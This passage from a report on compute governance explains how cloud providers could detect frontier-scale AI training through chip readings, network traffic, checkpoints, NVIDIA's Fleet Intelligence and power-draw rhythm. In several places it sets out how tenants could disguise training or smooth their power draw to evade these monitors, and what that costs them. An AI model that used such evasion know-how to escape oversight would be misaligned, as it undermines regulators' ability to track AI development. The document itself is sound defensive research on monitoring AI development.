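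This is true per token, but a provider doesn't usually know the number of tokens. If inference takes energy *e* per token, then:

energy for training on *N* tokens ≈ 3 × *e* × *N* = energy for inference on 3*N* tokens

An energy meter gives the same total for a chip that trained on one million tokens and a chip that ran inference on three million, so its readings can distinguish the two only if the provider knows how many tokens each chip processed. The provider can count them if it runs the model service itself. If it only rents out the chips, it could try to estimate the number from the tenant's internet traffic, but text takes up very little bandwidth and many tokens never leave the data centre. For example, a developer may use a model to generate training data for the next one.

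The factor of three also assumes that the two kinds of work use the chip the same way. During inference, the model first reads the user's text, many tokens at once, and then writes its answer one token at a time. Reading keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does, while writing leaves them waiting for memory.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training set-ups on one type of H100 and compared their ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic with that of training. The ratio fell within the training range in 101 of them (35 per cent), and reading text in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so 35 per cent is not an error rate to expect in practice, but the overlap shows that a snapshot of how hard a chip is working can't settle whether it is training.

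They also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training. That reflects how companies usually run inference, and a tenant running inference could load its chips more heavily. The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend separates training from inference by how the readings change over time, ignoring absolute levels of power and memory.

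The energy argument is more useful for checking what a tenant says about its work. If a tenant says its chips spent a month serving a certain number of tokens, but they used three times the energy that should take, the provider would have good reason to ask why. The cause might just be inefficient software.

### Why most alarms could be false

A false-positive rate of 3 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how many of the jobs are training. The published rates imply that training made up a little over half of Rahman and Tajdari's test windows. At a real provider the share might be far smaller. The proportion of alarms that are correct is:

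(recall × training runs) ÷ (recall × training runs + false-positive rate × other jobs)

If 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training runs, the classifier would catch 9.9 of them on average. It would also flag 3.06 per cent of the other 990, or about 30, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be right.

If the provider first uses its billing records to exclude every tenant too small for a frontier-scale run, 50 jobs remain, including the same 10 training runs. The classifier then wrongly flags about one of the other 40, and 89 per cent of its alarms are correct.

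| Jobs checked | Training runs among them | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 50, with only 43% of training caught | 10 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 78% |

The last row uses the worst result for disguised work. Most alarms would still be correct, but the classifier would miss nearly six of the ten runs. A provider that judged its system only by the share of alarms that were correct would not notice the missed runs.

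These figures use the published error rates as if they were per job, but they are per 30-second window. An hour-long inference job has 120 such windows, and about four of them would trigger a false alarm. A provider that flagged every job with at least one suspicious window would flag nearly all hour-long inference jobs. Combining the windows, for example by majority vote, would work better.

Voting would remove almost all errors if they were random. They probably aren't, because some kinds of inference may look like training from start to finish. The error rate per job could therefore be much lower than 3 per cent or about the same, and Rahman and Tajdari don't report it.

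Filtering out small tenants also removes small training runs that no threshold covers. The classifier detects training of any size, so it would correctly flag many of these among 1,000 jobs.

Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure that fits these numbers. The provider would look only at customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, verify who they are, and ask them to declare what the hardware is for. It would then run a classifier to check the declaration, and follow up where the result is uncertain. If the classifier raised an alarm, the provider would ask the customer about it before anyone reported it to a government.

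### What the network shows

Traffic between servers has a big advantage over chip readings because the provider's own switches carry it. Providers also have a business reason to watch it. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which network congestion caused more than 81 per cent of the slowdowns in large training jobs, and they name a similar monitoring system at Meta. The usual technique copies part of the traffic to a separate server, so it hardly affects the tenant's work. The records show each transfer's start time, sender, receiver, size, duration and the switches involved. The method does not need the traffic's contents, so encryption alone would not defeat it.

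Heim and colleagues list the signs they would expect from a frontier-scale training run. Tens of thousands of chips would be busy at a fairly constant rate, the servers would exchange data in patterns that match known ways of splitting a model across machines, and there would be little traffic to or from the internet. A service with many users would have steady internet traffic, and its internal activity would not follow a fixed cycle.

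Jiang and colleagues' system, LLMPrism, shows how much of this an operator can recover in practice. It has run on the Huawei platform since October 2024, and works as follows:

1. **Find the jobs.** If two chips exchange data, the system puts them in the same group. After one minute of traffic, it has a set of separate groups.
2. **Fill in the gaps.** Chips in the same server exchange data over internal links that the switches do not carry, so one job can appear as several groups. The system merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.
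3. **Sort the traffic.** Some transfers pass intermediate results from one part of the model to the next. These are small and all the same size. Gradient exchanges are much larger and come in varying sizes.
4. **Mark the cycles.** The system uses the pauses between gradient exchanges to find where each training cycle begins and ends.

LLMPrism used one minute of network traffic to find 19 training jobs in a cluster of 2,880 chips, and engineers confirmed the jobs with the internal teams that ran them. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it correctly identified the type of every connection. Its timeline for another 1,024-chip job matched the job's own logs to within 0.3 per cent.

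Providers may not know by default how their tenants' jobs communicate, but LLMPrism recovered much of that information without the tenant's help or software on the tenant's servers. The method should work equally well on bare metal if the provider runs the switches. On a whole leased site, where the tenant usually runs the network, the landlord would not see this information.

Jiang and colleagues, however, built their system to find faults on a platform designed for training models. Its first step treats any group of communicating chips as a training job. They did not test it on inference, which can also spread one model over several servers, or on tenants trying to mislead them. The perfect scores therefore show that a provider can reconstruct a job it already knows is training. The regular gradient exchanges should also distinguish training from inference, but someone would have to measure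 how often they fail to.

### What stays inside the server

Engineers often split a single calculation across several chips, which requires so much communication that they usually keep it within one server, where the traffic doesn't cross the provider's switches. LLMPrism also counts the time between transfers as computing time, so it can't distinguish idle chips from busy ones during that time. Network records can therefore show how many chips are in a job and how long each cycle takes, but the provider can only guess how much computation a cycle contains.

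Chip readings could fill that gap. Rahman and Tajdari say that their classifier learned to recognise the traffic between chips in a server during training, and that this helped it detect disguised runs on several chips. But none of their nine readings measures that traffic directly, and they list it as an extra signal for a stronger monitor. The classifier must have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power or in how busy the chips were.

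### Saved copies of the model

Storage is another source of readings that a provider may control. *L4* (2025), which shares several authors with *LLMPrism*, describes how a job runs on what appears to be the same platform. The system sets aside servers and storage, loads the data and any existing model from remote storage, and then starts the training cycles, saving checkpoints along the way.

At two bytes per parameter (a 16-bit number), one copy of Upstage's model takes 204 gigabytes. Training checkpoints usually also include extra numbers for each parameter, so they can be several times larger. A provider that ran the storage would see a burst of writes of nearly the same size every few hours. An inference service loads a model of similar size when it starts, but doesn't need to keep writing new copies.

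The size of a checkpoint file gives the provider a rough upper limit on the size of the model. However, these inferences come from how training works, and a tenant may keep its checkpoints on its own storage or with another company. A provider can reasonably look at checkpoints, but the evidence for this signal is much weaker than for chip readings or network traffic.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

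Chip readings may also reach the company that made the chips. NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence service generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator installs a program on each server, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The operator can then see the state of all its chips on a dashboard. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it does, and it developed the service with feedback from cloud providers including Lambda and IREN.

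NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent collects. Some of it identifies the machine, including each chip's serial number, the server's public and private internet addresses, and its operating system version. The rest is a continuous stream of readings such as clock speeds, memory use, temperatures and errors. A description published with the agent's source code also lists power draw, how busy the chips are, and network use.

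These readings overlap a good deal with Rahman and Tajdari's nine. If the service collected them often enough, NVIDIA could in principle run a similar classifier on them. NVIDIA presents the service as a tool for maintenance and tracking hardware, and more recently for fighting smuggling.

The service was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Partners get NVIDIA's endorsement and preferred access to its chips. It was unclear then whether existing partners also had to join. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported that partners would need to join to keep their status.

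On 30 November, NVIDIA went further. It will require all neocloud providers (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the data will let NVIDIA confirm the identity and location of chips during inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. NVIDIA has not said what happens to a provider that fails to comply.

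The new rule is about where chips are and would help much less in finding out what they are doing. The agent runs in the server's operating system, which on bare metal belongs to the tenant. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the service is also free for customers who rent chips, so a tenant could install the agent, but it is unclear how a provider would make a tenant do so. The agent can check that a chip's firmware (its built-in software) is genuine, which is only part of the protection against forged readings that Rahman and Tajdari ask for.

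Fleet Intelligence also covers far fewer chips than the largest developers have. By late November, it covered more than 100,000 chips, compared with the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI alone. The requirement for neoclouds also exempts US providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

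## What electricity use reveals

A bare-metal tenant can withhold or tamper with its chip readings, but its chips still need electricity, and large training runs use it in an unusual way. In each cycle the chips compute, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes much less. *EasyRider* reports that an H100's power draw drops by about 80 per cent within milliseconds. All the chips in a synchronous run do this together, so the power draw of the whole job rises and falls about once a second.

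Whether the chips' power draw rises and falls in step matters more than how much each chip's draw changes. If 10,000 chips each swing by 100 watts in step, the total swings by 1 megawatt. If they swing independently, most of the rises and falls cancel out and the total varies by only about 10 kilowatts, because the sum of independent variations grows with the square root of the number of chips.

Companies that run large clusters have to deal with these power swings in practice. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the same pattern at the rack, then across the data centre, and finally at the grid connection, with swings of tens or even hundreds of megawatts. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the swings keep getting larger.

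Inference has no such rhythm, because requests start and end at irregular times and separate copies of the service run independently. A chip draws a burst of power while it reads a prompt and less while it writes the answer, so total power can still vary a lot, but not at regular intervals.

Providers studied the difference in power use between training and inference for commercial reasons before anyone proposed using it for oversight. In *POLCA*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) wanted to connect more of Microsoft's AI servers to the same power supply, which is safe only if the servers rarely reach their peak together. According to a survey, *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), they found that training can strain a building's power equipment, while inference leaves more spare capacity. Their simulations suggested that a provider could fit 30 per cent more servers into an existing inference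 cluster. A provider that relies on this spare capacity has a commercial reason to know which racks are training.

### Where to put the meter

A provider can measure power at several points between the chip and the grid. The further the meter is from the chip, the more equipment it covers at once.

| Meter position | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cable feeding one chip | One chip | Needs a probe inside the server |
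| Server | The server's chips, processors and fans | Readings may be slow or incomplete |
| Rack or power panel | Several servers, often all one tenant's | Provider must match panels to tenants |
| Building | All tenants, plus cooling | Mixes everyone's use together |

The meter also has to be fast, because one that only totals energy for a monthly bill averages out the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues expect a meter added to an existing rack or building to take about ten readings a second, a millionth as many as the fastest probes on a chip's cable.

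### A probe on one chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings, ten of each workload. The workloads were 17 open models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 others such as sorting and matrix multiplication.

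The classifier uses 30 features of each recording of a chip's current, mostly measures of how much of the fluctuation is fast and how much is slow. It decides whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not seen before. Training made up 510 of the recordings, so always answering "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 1/256 as many readings.

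A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so the classifier could not rely on the exchange phase. Training stood out mainly because of the update step, when the chip changes the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit that step, which would explain why the chip draws less power then.

They then recorded 680 examples of training disguised in four ways. To see how the classifier would handle a new disguise, they tested it on each one after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent under the other, a kind of partial fine-tuning that had also been hardest for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Adding a rule that searches for the brief power dip during the update raised this to at least 98 per cent. They set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their original recordings,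 but it caused some on recordings they had held back.

The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. At those rates, the run in the earlier example would need roughly 53,000 to 124,000 H100s, rather than 38,000, to finish in the same time. The tests covered only fine-tuning on one chip, so these figures are a rough guide to how much speed a frontier-scale run would lose.

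The 97 per cent figure may not carry over to a provider's real customers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two published versions of the classifier on his recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguised workloads labelled all of the prompt-reading inference as training. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of it, but missed one hidden training run completely. His recordings used a different model and a somewhat different measuring set-up, so a provider would need to test any such classifier on its customers' workloads.

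### Following the rhythm of a whole data centre

Kimpson and colleagues work at the other end of the scale, with one meter for a whole facility. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. For training they used a model that Ko and Zhu had developed to study effects on the grid, in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). The simulation has five parts:

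1. **Training.** Each run has its own rhythm. Power stays near its peak while the chips compute and falls by about 30 per cent while they exchange results. The length of each cycle varies randomly by about 10 per cent.
2. **Drift.** One slow component delays the whole run, so the rhythm also wanders over time.
3. **Inference.** Power averages about half its peak, with strong irregular fluctuations and short pulses when prompts arrive.
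4. **The facility.** One job dominates, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background. The dominant job is training in some simulations and inference in the others.
5. **The meter.** It takes 20 readings a second for five minutes and adds a little random error.

The drift makes detection difficult, because a program that searches for one fixed frequency loses the signal when the rhythm moves. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that follows a moving frequency:

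1. Cut the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, calculate how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Compare each frequency with the typical level in the same piece. The logarithm of the ratio is its contrast.
4. Find the best path through the 36 pieces, choosing one frequency in each. The path gains the contrast of every frequency it passes through and loses one point for each step it moves up or down the list of frequencies.
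5. Divide the total by 36 to get the score:

score = (sum of contrasts − number of frequency steps) ÷ 36

A training run leaves a bright line that changes frequency slowly, so a single path can follow it and keep a high contrast almost throughout. During inference, the brightest frequency jumps around, and a path loses points each time it follows a jump. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, a score that only 1 per cent of the simulations without a dominant training run exceeded.

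The tracker detected every undisguised run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96 per cent with the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent with no drift and 23 per cent with moderate drift.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second lowered detection about as much, because a one-second average often includes a whole rise and fall in power use. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking its readings needs about 3.4 readings a second.

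### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, for a total of 46 settings. In 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Only extreme versions of one kind, which makes training much less regular, hid more than half of the recordings, and the most effective version hid 73 per cent.

These disguises make the model learn less from the same amount of computation, though they don't slow the chips down. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a small language model with 30 million parameters on a real chip. To reach the same quality, it needed 93 per cent more compute under the most effective disguise and 267 per cent more under another. They don't know whether the figures hold for frontier models. If they do, the tenant in the 38,000-chip example would need at least 73,000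 chips for the same 90 days. Its rent would rise to between $303 million and $351 million, which would make it more conspicuous in the billing records.

A real run lasts for months, so the provider can also combine many recordings. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 24-hour runs and scored each five-minute window in turn. For each window they worked out *p*, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and converted it into a multiplier:

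multiplier = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

A window with a score that half of training-free windows would match (*p* = 0.5) has a multiplier of about 0.7, while one with a score that only 1 in 100 would match has a multiplier of 5. The program multiplies these together through the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays at about 0.1 per cent however long the provider watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, the program raised three alarms.

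| Time watched | Share of runs caught, most effective disguise |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

The program caught every run within six hours under the version of the disguise that used 267 per cent more compute. Watching for longer would not catch the rest of the runs in the table, though. The product did not tend to grow for 25 of the 200 runs, so this test would probably never have flagged them.

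### Other loads with a rhythm

All the detection rates for the tracker come from simulations. Ko and Zhu took their values from published measurements, but could not test their model closely because companies keep facility-level data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

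Some regular cycles in electricity use probably come from something other than frontier-scale training. Companies sometimes work through a large fixed batch of inference jobs or use separate groups of servers just for reading prompts, and both can produce regular cycles. So can a scientific program that repeats the same calculation. A chip's own power management can also produce one, and Kimpson and colleagues measured such an oscillation on an NVIDIA A100, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. The tracker also responds to small training runs that no rule covers.

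Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector keep a list of known false signals for each facility, as operators of gravitational-wave detectors do. A cloud provider could do this more easily than an inspector, because it can watch its own equipment for months and ask a tenant what it was running.

### Checking for undeclared work

Kimpson's study of supply current deals with look-alike loads by asking the operator to declare its work in advance, and then looking for anything else. He used a probe on one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The check has four steps:

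1. Record the chip doing the declared work.
2. Use some of the recordings to build a program that scores how unusual each five-second window is. The program gets no examples of training.
3. Use separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5 per cent of them exceed.
4. Monitor the chip continuously, and raise an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

On the main test day, Kimpson hid 192 training episodes, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, inside ordinary inference. He excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188, usually within about 3 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. That is too little inference to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour while a chip serves users.

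The monitor's weak point is its recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately. When he included idle time only in the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. The monitor would also fail silently if training got into the recordings. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they know about. This may not be enough, because a monitor can detect ordinary training and still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

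An alarm means the chip is running undeclared work, which may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. This makes the method hard to use with ordinary cloud tenants, who change their software whenever they like without telling the provider. A provider would need contract terms, or a law, requiring large tenants to declare their work. Kimpson also tested only one small model on one chip, and a developer that serves many models would have much more to declare and record.

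### From energy to amount of computation

Avellar and Grunewald's proposal includes estimating a customer's compute from its power consumption when the provider has no better data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that this is difficult if the customer has something to hide. Their starting point is a simple formula:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

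An electricity meter measures only total energy use, not the number of operations. Measurements on an A100 GPU ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A provider that had a perfect meter and knew the number format could therefore still be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of two.

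Kimpson and colleagues wanted to know how much extra work an operator could hide if it declared some work honestly. The limit on energy is:

hidden work ≤ (range of energy per operation × declared work + range of overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. They express the answer as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. For 16-bit declared work, the worst case comes when that work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity:

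- The energy limit is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16, where 0.51 is the energy per hidden operation in picojoules and 0.26 comes from the overhead.
- The time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16, since 58 per cent of the time is free and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic. This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every quantity takes the value that most helps the cheater. In real runs that matched the energy use of honest ones, Kimpson and colleagues hid up to 0.41 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The true worst case for this chip is somewhere between the two figures.

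The limit falls as the inspector learns or assumes more about the hidden work. Each row below adds a condition to the row above it.

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy the declared work should take, from running it again elsewhere | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles a real language model | 0.071 |
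| The chip is never cold and empty | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, since the energy per operation changes with it. Without that, the limit stays around 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for observing the clock independently is ready to use. Real training would probably use 16-bit arithmetic, which lowers the first figure to 0.66 and the second to 0.23.

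The measurements also covered one chip at a time, and there is no version of the calculation for a whole facility. Total electricity use is still clearly a worse guide to FLOP than billed chip-hours, but it can show that a cluster was mostly idle, which would help a provider correct its theoretical budget.

### When the provider owns the meter

An inspector has to allow for batteries or other equipment that the operator may have installed behind the meter, but a provider that rents out virtual machines or bare-metal servers does not, because the tenant controls only software. The provider can also tune its detector on power recordings from its own building, including training runs that a cooperative tenant has confirmed.

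A provider can also place meters close to the tenant's servers. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts per H100, a run on 38,000 chips draws about 55 megawatts, enough to fill 18 main switchboards of the size Meta uses. Most of those switchboards, and the panels below them, would supply only that run. Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive and, at Kimpson's sampling rate, would produce about 15 gigabytes of data a second. But chips in a synchronous run all do similar work, so a provider could probe a small sample.

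None of the four 2026 studies measured a real cloud tenant, so this advantage is so far theoretical. Much depends on how often a provider's existing sensors record data. Sensors installed to prevent overloads may store a reading only every few seconds or minutes, in which case the provider would have to change their settings or replace them.

If several tenants share a building, the meter at the grid connection records their combined use. A training run can still be detected in that total. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker found the main run even when it made up only a fifth of the AI load. But an alarm from that meter shows only that somebody in the building is probably training. The provider can identify the tenant from the panels that feed each one, but the power company, or a host state that relies on its data, cannot.

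A provider that leases out a whole site is in much the same position as an inspector. It may have a meter at the site boundary, but the tenant controls the equipment behind the meter and could install batteries there.

### Smoothing the load for the grid

Operators have good reasons to remove the signal that these methods depend on. A grid has to balance supply and demand constantly, and large, fast swings in demand make this harder. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that they can also overheat transformers and set off vibrations in generators. In Ko and Zhu's simulations of two power grids, oscillations became severe when the rhythm of training matched one of the grid's natural frequencies. According to *EasyRider*, some new data centres have already been rejected because of these risks.

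*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes guidance on smoothing power use from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. It lists software, chip-level smoothing and energy storage in the racks as methods, and points to connection rules that limit the size of oscillations at particular frequencies. A tenant or provider that smooths its load may therefore simply be following the rules.

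How much smoothing hinders detection depends on where it happens. The prototype in *EasyRider* stores energy at the rack and turns a sudden 80 per cent drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A meter on the grid side and sensors in the panels that feed the rack would then record almost nothing of a one-second cycle. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge once per cycle to keep the load flat. A provider can do this in its own building, even inside the racks, but a host state with access only to the power company's meter would lose the signal.

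Smoothing inside the chip is harder to get around. NVIDIA has given its GB200 chips adjustable limits on how fast their power can change, a minimum power level, and a delay before power drops. The minimum keeps the chip drawing power while it waits for the exchange, so every meter outside the chip records a smaller swing. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar effect by raising the power during the exchange phase, and the tracker still found every run. None of the four studies tested detection on real chips with smoothing switched on. Smoothing could also weaken the evidence from a probe on the chip's cable, since Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule depends on a brief dip in power that a minimum level would make shallower.

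## Telling one frontier run from many smaller or split jobs

A provider can know that a tenant is training, and on how many chips, without knowing whether 10^26 FLOP went into one model. A tenant can train around the clock on thousands of chips without using that much on any single model. It can also use more than 10^26 FLOP on one model while each of its providers sees only part of the work.

### A large budget without a large run

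Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs for released models took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never released.

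MiniMax is a useful case because it rents all its research compute from cloud companies. It spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a chip with the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100. On those assumptions, the bill converts into FLOP as follows.

| MiniMax, one year | Chip-hours | FLOP at 34% utilisation | FLOP at 100% utilisation |
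|---|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 47–94 million | 0.6–1.1 × 10^26 | 1.7–3.3 × 10^26 |
| All final runs together | 11–21 million | 1.3–2.6 × 10^25 | 3.8–7.6 × 10^25 |

If MiniMax had rented all its compute from one provider, and that provider had cautiously assumed 100 per cent utilisation, the bill would have put MiniMax over the threshold. But on Denain and Wu's central estimates, its final runs combined would not have reached 10^26. These estimates are rough, and the largest item, a video model called Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

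A growing bill is not a reliable sign of a growing run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

### Several models on the same chips

Five training runs the size of GPT-4's use about as much compute as one run of 10^26 FLOP, based on an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100 equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once.

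If the five runs happen at the same time, a provider that operates the network can probably distinguish them from a single large run, because the 38,000 chips would show up as five groups instead of one.

Five runs one after another are harder to tell apart from one long run, because the network then shows one large group the whole time. A single long run also consists of many sessions, as Upstage's did, each starting from a saved checkpoint. A provider that hosts the storage might notice a session loading a saved model, but fine-tuning starts the same way. To find out whether the tenant is continuing a run or starting on another model, the provider has to ask the tenant or look at customer content.

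Fine-tuning can also account for a large part of a model's total compute. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor reports that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If a rule also counted the base model's compute, no single company's hardware would have done all the counted training, even though nobody had hidden anything.

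When a cloud company serves a developer's model itself, it can exclude the chips it uses for this when it estimates how much training the developer could have done. Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over those chips, and so could not switch them to research. Chips are harder to exclude when the developer runs its own service, because it can switch them between serving and research.

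### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

Reinforcement learning creates the opposite problem, because most of the chips in a training run may be doing something that looks like inference. A model learns from its own attempts at tasks, in a loop that Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe roughly like this:

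1. **Sampling.** The current model writes several answers to each of a batch of tasks, such as maths problems.
2. **Scoring.** A checking program, or another model, gives each answer a score.
3. **Update.** Training chips change the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. **Copying.** The chips that write the answers receive the new parameters, and the loop starts again.

If the steps run one after another, then:

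time per loop = sampling + scoring + update + copying

Sampling uses the same software that companies use to serve models to customers. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which sampling took roughly 70, 85 and more than 90 per cent of the time. In their own tests, it took 49 per cent with fairly short answers and 58 per cent with longer chains of reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that sampling can use 70 per cent of the computing resources when answers can be up to 16,000 tokens long.

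These figures matter more now than they did two years ago. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the later stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a SemiAnalysis estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, in which pre-training falls from 67 per cent of compute at the start of 2024 to 7 per cent at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5 to 55 per cent.

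The SemiAnalysis figures are estimates, least certain for the later quarters. They are also counted differently from those of Denain and Wu, who found that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The 67 per cent presumably includes pre-training experiments. If the estimate is about right, and sampling takes 70 per cent of the compute in that 55 per cent, then nearly two-fifths of the two companies' compute is training work that looks like inference, over five times the share for pre-training.

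Methods for spotting training from outside rely mostly on the update step. Kimpson and colleagues' power tracker, for example, looks for a cycle that repeats about once a second. *SortedRL* reports that one round of sampling takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion parameters and is limited by memory speed, as ordinary serving is. A single answer can take much longer in software engineering tasks. Lambert shows data from a Microsoft AI run in which the median attempt lasted 93 minutes and involved 249 exchanges with tools.

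Some developers save time by having one group of chips sample while another updates the model. The updating group should look like ordinary training, and the sampling group should look like a service with many users. A classifier that labelled every chip correctly would label most of the run as inference.

Two other signs could still distinguish reinforcement learning from a service for customers. A customer service sends its answers over the internet, whereas in reinforcement learning nearly all of them stay with the developer. The chips that generate samples also need new parameters at regular intervals, unlike the chips running an ordinary service. A provider that operates the network could look for both signs, but they are only expected from how the method works, and someone would have to measure how reliable they are.

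Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to convert chip-hours into FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20 per cent in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another. At 10 per cent, the 38,000 H100s of the earlier example would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, less than a third of the threshold, but the bill would be the same as for a pre-training run of 10^26 FLOP.

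It is unclear which compute should count toward a training run's total. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. If a rule doesn't specify this, even a provider that measures compute perfectly can't tell whether such a run is above the threshold.

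### Splitting a run

A developer could split a large training run over time, into a series of jobs that each stay below the threshold. It could also spread the run over several accounts, providers or countries at once. Seferis and Fist (2026) call this "compute structuring" in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. In banking, structuring means splitting a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid the reports that many countries require. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists recognising split training runs among the unsolved problems in classifying workloads.

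Spreading a run over time does little to hide it if one provider rents out all the chips, because that provider can add up the chip-hours. A run split across providers is harder to detect, since each one has records of only its own share.

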